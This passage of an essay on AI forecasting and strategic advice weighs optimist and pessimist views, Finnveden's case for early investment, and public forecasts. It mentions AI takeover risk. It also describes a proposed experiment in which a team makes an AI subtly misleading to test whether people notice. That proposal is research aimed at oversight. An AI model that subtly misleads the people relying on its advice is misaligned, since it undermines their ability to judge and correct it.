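An optimist can point out that AI forecasting already provides some help. A company can get AI forecasts on hundreds of short-range questions a day, such as whether a rival will release a new model within 90 days or whether a bill will pass this session. These forecasts are about as accurate as the best human forecasters', and no team of superforecasters could cover that many questions. People who make decisions about AI often have to guess at such things, and better forecasts would help them even without AI advice on what to do.

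The optimist can also argue that broader judgment is probably coming without much special effort. AI forecasting caught up mostly because general models got better at reasoning and using tools, and a strategist needs both. Claude's improvement at choosing research steps fits this account. AI could also do well on the kinds of judgment where nobody has tested it against skilled people, which is most of them. When Csaszar and colleagues tested it on choosing promising ventures, the best model did very well.

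If the optimist is right, AI only has to be good enough before the deadlines to warn people off the worst mistakes. A waiting period would give people a chance to ask it for advice.

The case for pessimism rests on the questions a company will face when the wait is over. One is whether another three months of safety work would make the next model less dangerous. Answering it requires a causal forecast, and nobody has compared AI with skilled people on those. Another is whether competitors will hold back if the company does. That requires a conditional forecast, and AI was worse than top superforecasters at those, according to the researchers Alexander asked in November. A third is how much better the next model will be, which both AI and human forecasters have tended to underestimate. Good short-range forecasts would help a little with each of these questions but wouldn't settle any of them.

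Even if the new model's advice on all three was excellent, the company couldn't confirm this in 90 days, because most of the outcomes would be months or years away and some would never be observable. People who stood to lose billions of dollars by not building a successor would have strong reason to doubt advice against it and little reason to look for flaws in advice to go ahead. Meanwhile, AI's share of the research at Anthropic rose steeply in 2026, and no measure of strategic judgment has risen comparably.

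AI seems likely to acquire much of this judgment, as the optimist expects, but people seem unlikely to know how far to trust it when they first need it, as the pessimist expects. Measuring conditional forecasting properly could soon resolve some of the uncertainty. If AI matched top superforecasters at this by the spring of 2027, conditional forecasting would have followed ordinary forecasting by less than a year. If AI was still well behind, a company deciding in 2027 whether to let a model build its successor would probably lack good AI advice on how the company's rivals would respond.

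### Finnveden's case for investing early

Lukas Finnveden, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks people should do AI forecasting and strategic analysis now, so that the work is ready when the most important decisions come. He believes most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone powerful wants a takeover, but many underestimate the danger. He says his estimate of the chance of a takeover would fall by more than half if he expected powerful people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

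He thinks good advice will be possible eventually, even if people neglect it for now, but he worries about delay. An AI company that had concentrated on technical research might need time to turn its models into good strategic advisers, and it could make serious mistakes in the meantime. Starting early could also be easier. People who reason badly have trouble telling which new methods would help them reason better, so poor methods can persist. People are also more willing to support a new method while they still expect it to agree with them. A government that has already received criticism of its policy from an AI forecaster may not want to pay for a better one.

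Finnveden recommends projects that will still be useful when models are much larger, and that companies aren't already funding heavily for other reasons. Metaculus's surveys suggest he is right to worry about work soon becoming obsolete, since most of the habits associated with success among bot makers in autumn 2025 were no longer associated with it by spring. Finnveden also sees some value in short-lived projects if they show companies and governments what AI advice could do for them and lead them to invest in it.

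His most specific proposal concerns long-range forecasts, which nobody can score in time to learn from. Researchers would use shorter forecasts, over a few months, to find out which kinds of argument tend to produce accurate ones, and put the lessons in terms people can understand, such as how well arguments from analogy work. They would then use those lessons to judge an AI's reasoning about the next decade. A separate team would try to make an AI subtly misleading, to see whether people taking its advice noticed. If people didn't notice in these short-range tests, they shouldn't expect to notice when an AI misled them about the long term.

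None of this requires forecasting accuracy to be a leading indicator. If rising forecasting scores reliably meant that good strategic advice was about a year away, there would be less need to invest in it. Finnveden's case for investing is stronger if judgment lags behind forecasting accuracy, or if nobody can tell whether it will.

The laboratory depends on lessons from short forecasts carrying over to long ones, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. The models in the Freeciv tests were far too confident about the distant future, and a researcher who had studied only their short-range forecasts would have underestimated the problem. Lessons about which arguments to trust might carry over better than lessons about how confident to be.

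### The case for public AI forecasts

Early in 2026, someone at FutureSearch argued for using AI to publish forecasts on the questions that matter most for AI policy. The company could benefit if the idea caught on, but the proposal is for a grant-funded public service. Prediction markets already publish accurate probabilities, but mostly on unimportant questions, and traders have no reason to explain their bets. AI labor is cheap and doesn't need prize money. Many AI agents could divide up a hard question, check one another's work, and save their findings for the next question, rather than repeat the same research as hundreds of competing forecasters do.

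The forecasts would be public because the people who most need to hear that a plan is dangerous may never ask. Suppose an AI company plans to race ahead so that a less careful rival doesn't get there first. A prominent forecast that the last stage of the race would probably go badly might persuade the company to give up the plan, or at least make it answer the argument. Many people would come across the forecast through their chatbots without looking for it. Public forecasts could also help with the problem Goldhaber describes, in which rival governments fear that their competitors are getting different advice, because all of them could read the same forecasts.

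One suggested subject is the order in which AI's abilities will arrive. If AI can give wise long-term advice before it drastically changes the world, people should aim for a stable situation and leave the hardest questions until they have that advice. Otherwise, they should work now on tools for understanding the long term.

A small experiment tested whether AI could write and research forecasting questions. A program broke 12 broad questions about AI strategy into narrower ones that someone could eventually score. A person picked the 36 most promising, and an AI agent wrote ten research questions for each. Agents then researched five of the 36 in full and produced forecasts. Some of the questions were good, such as whether the United States and China would set up a joint group to verify AI safety commitments by the end of 2027. At least one had a deadline that was probably too early to be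 informative. Because a person chose the best results at two stages, the experiment shows that AI can sometimes write useful questions, but not how often. It also didn't test whether the forecasts were accurate or changed anyone's mind.

The argument that public forecasts could improve debate doesn't require forecasting to improve before judgment does. It also applies if both improve together, or even if AI never becomes good at anything but forecasting. But the forecasts would have to be accurate on long-range questions with little precedent, where the evidence is thinnest. If they weren't, their careful sourcing would make a wrong answer more convincing.

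People would also have to take the forecasts seriously when they were unwelcome. Even Alexander, who has high hopes for AI forecasters, set aside the low odds they gave a treaty to slow down AI. He may have been right to, but an AI company whose whole strategy depended on a forecast being wrong could do the same.
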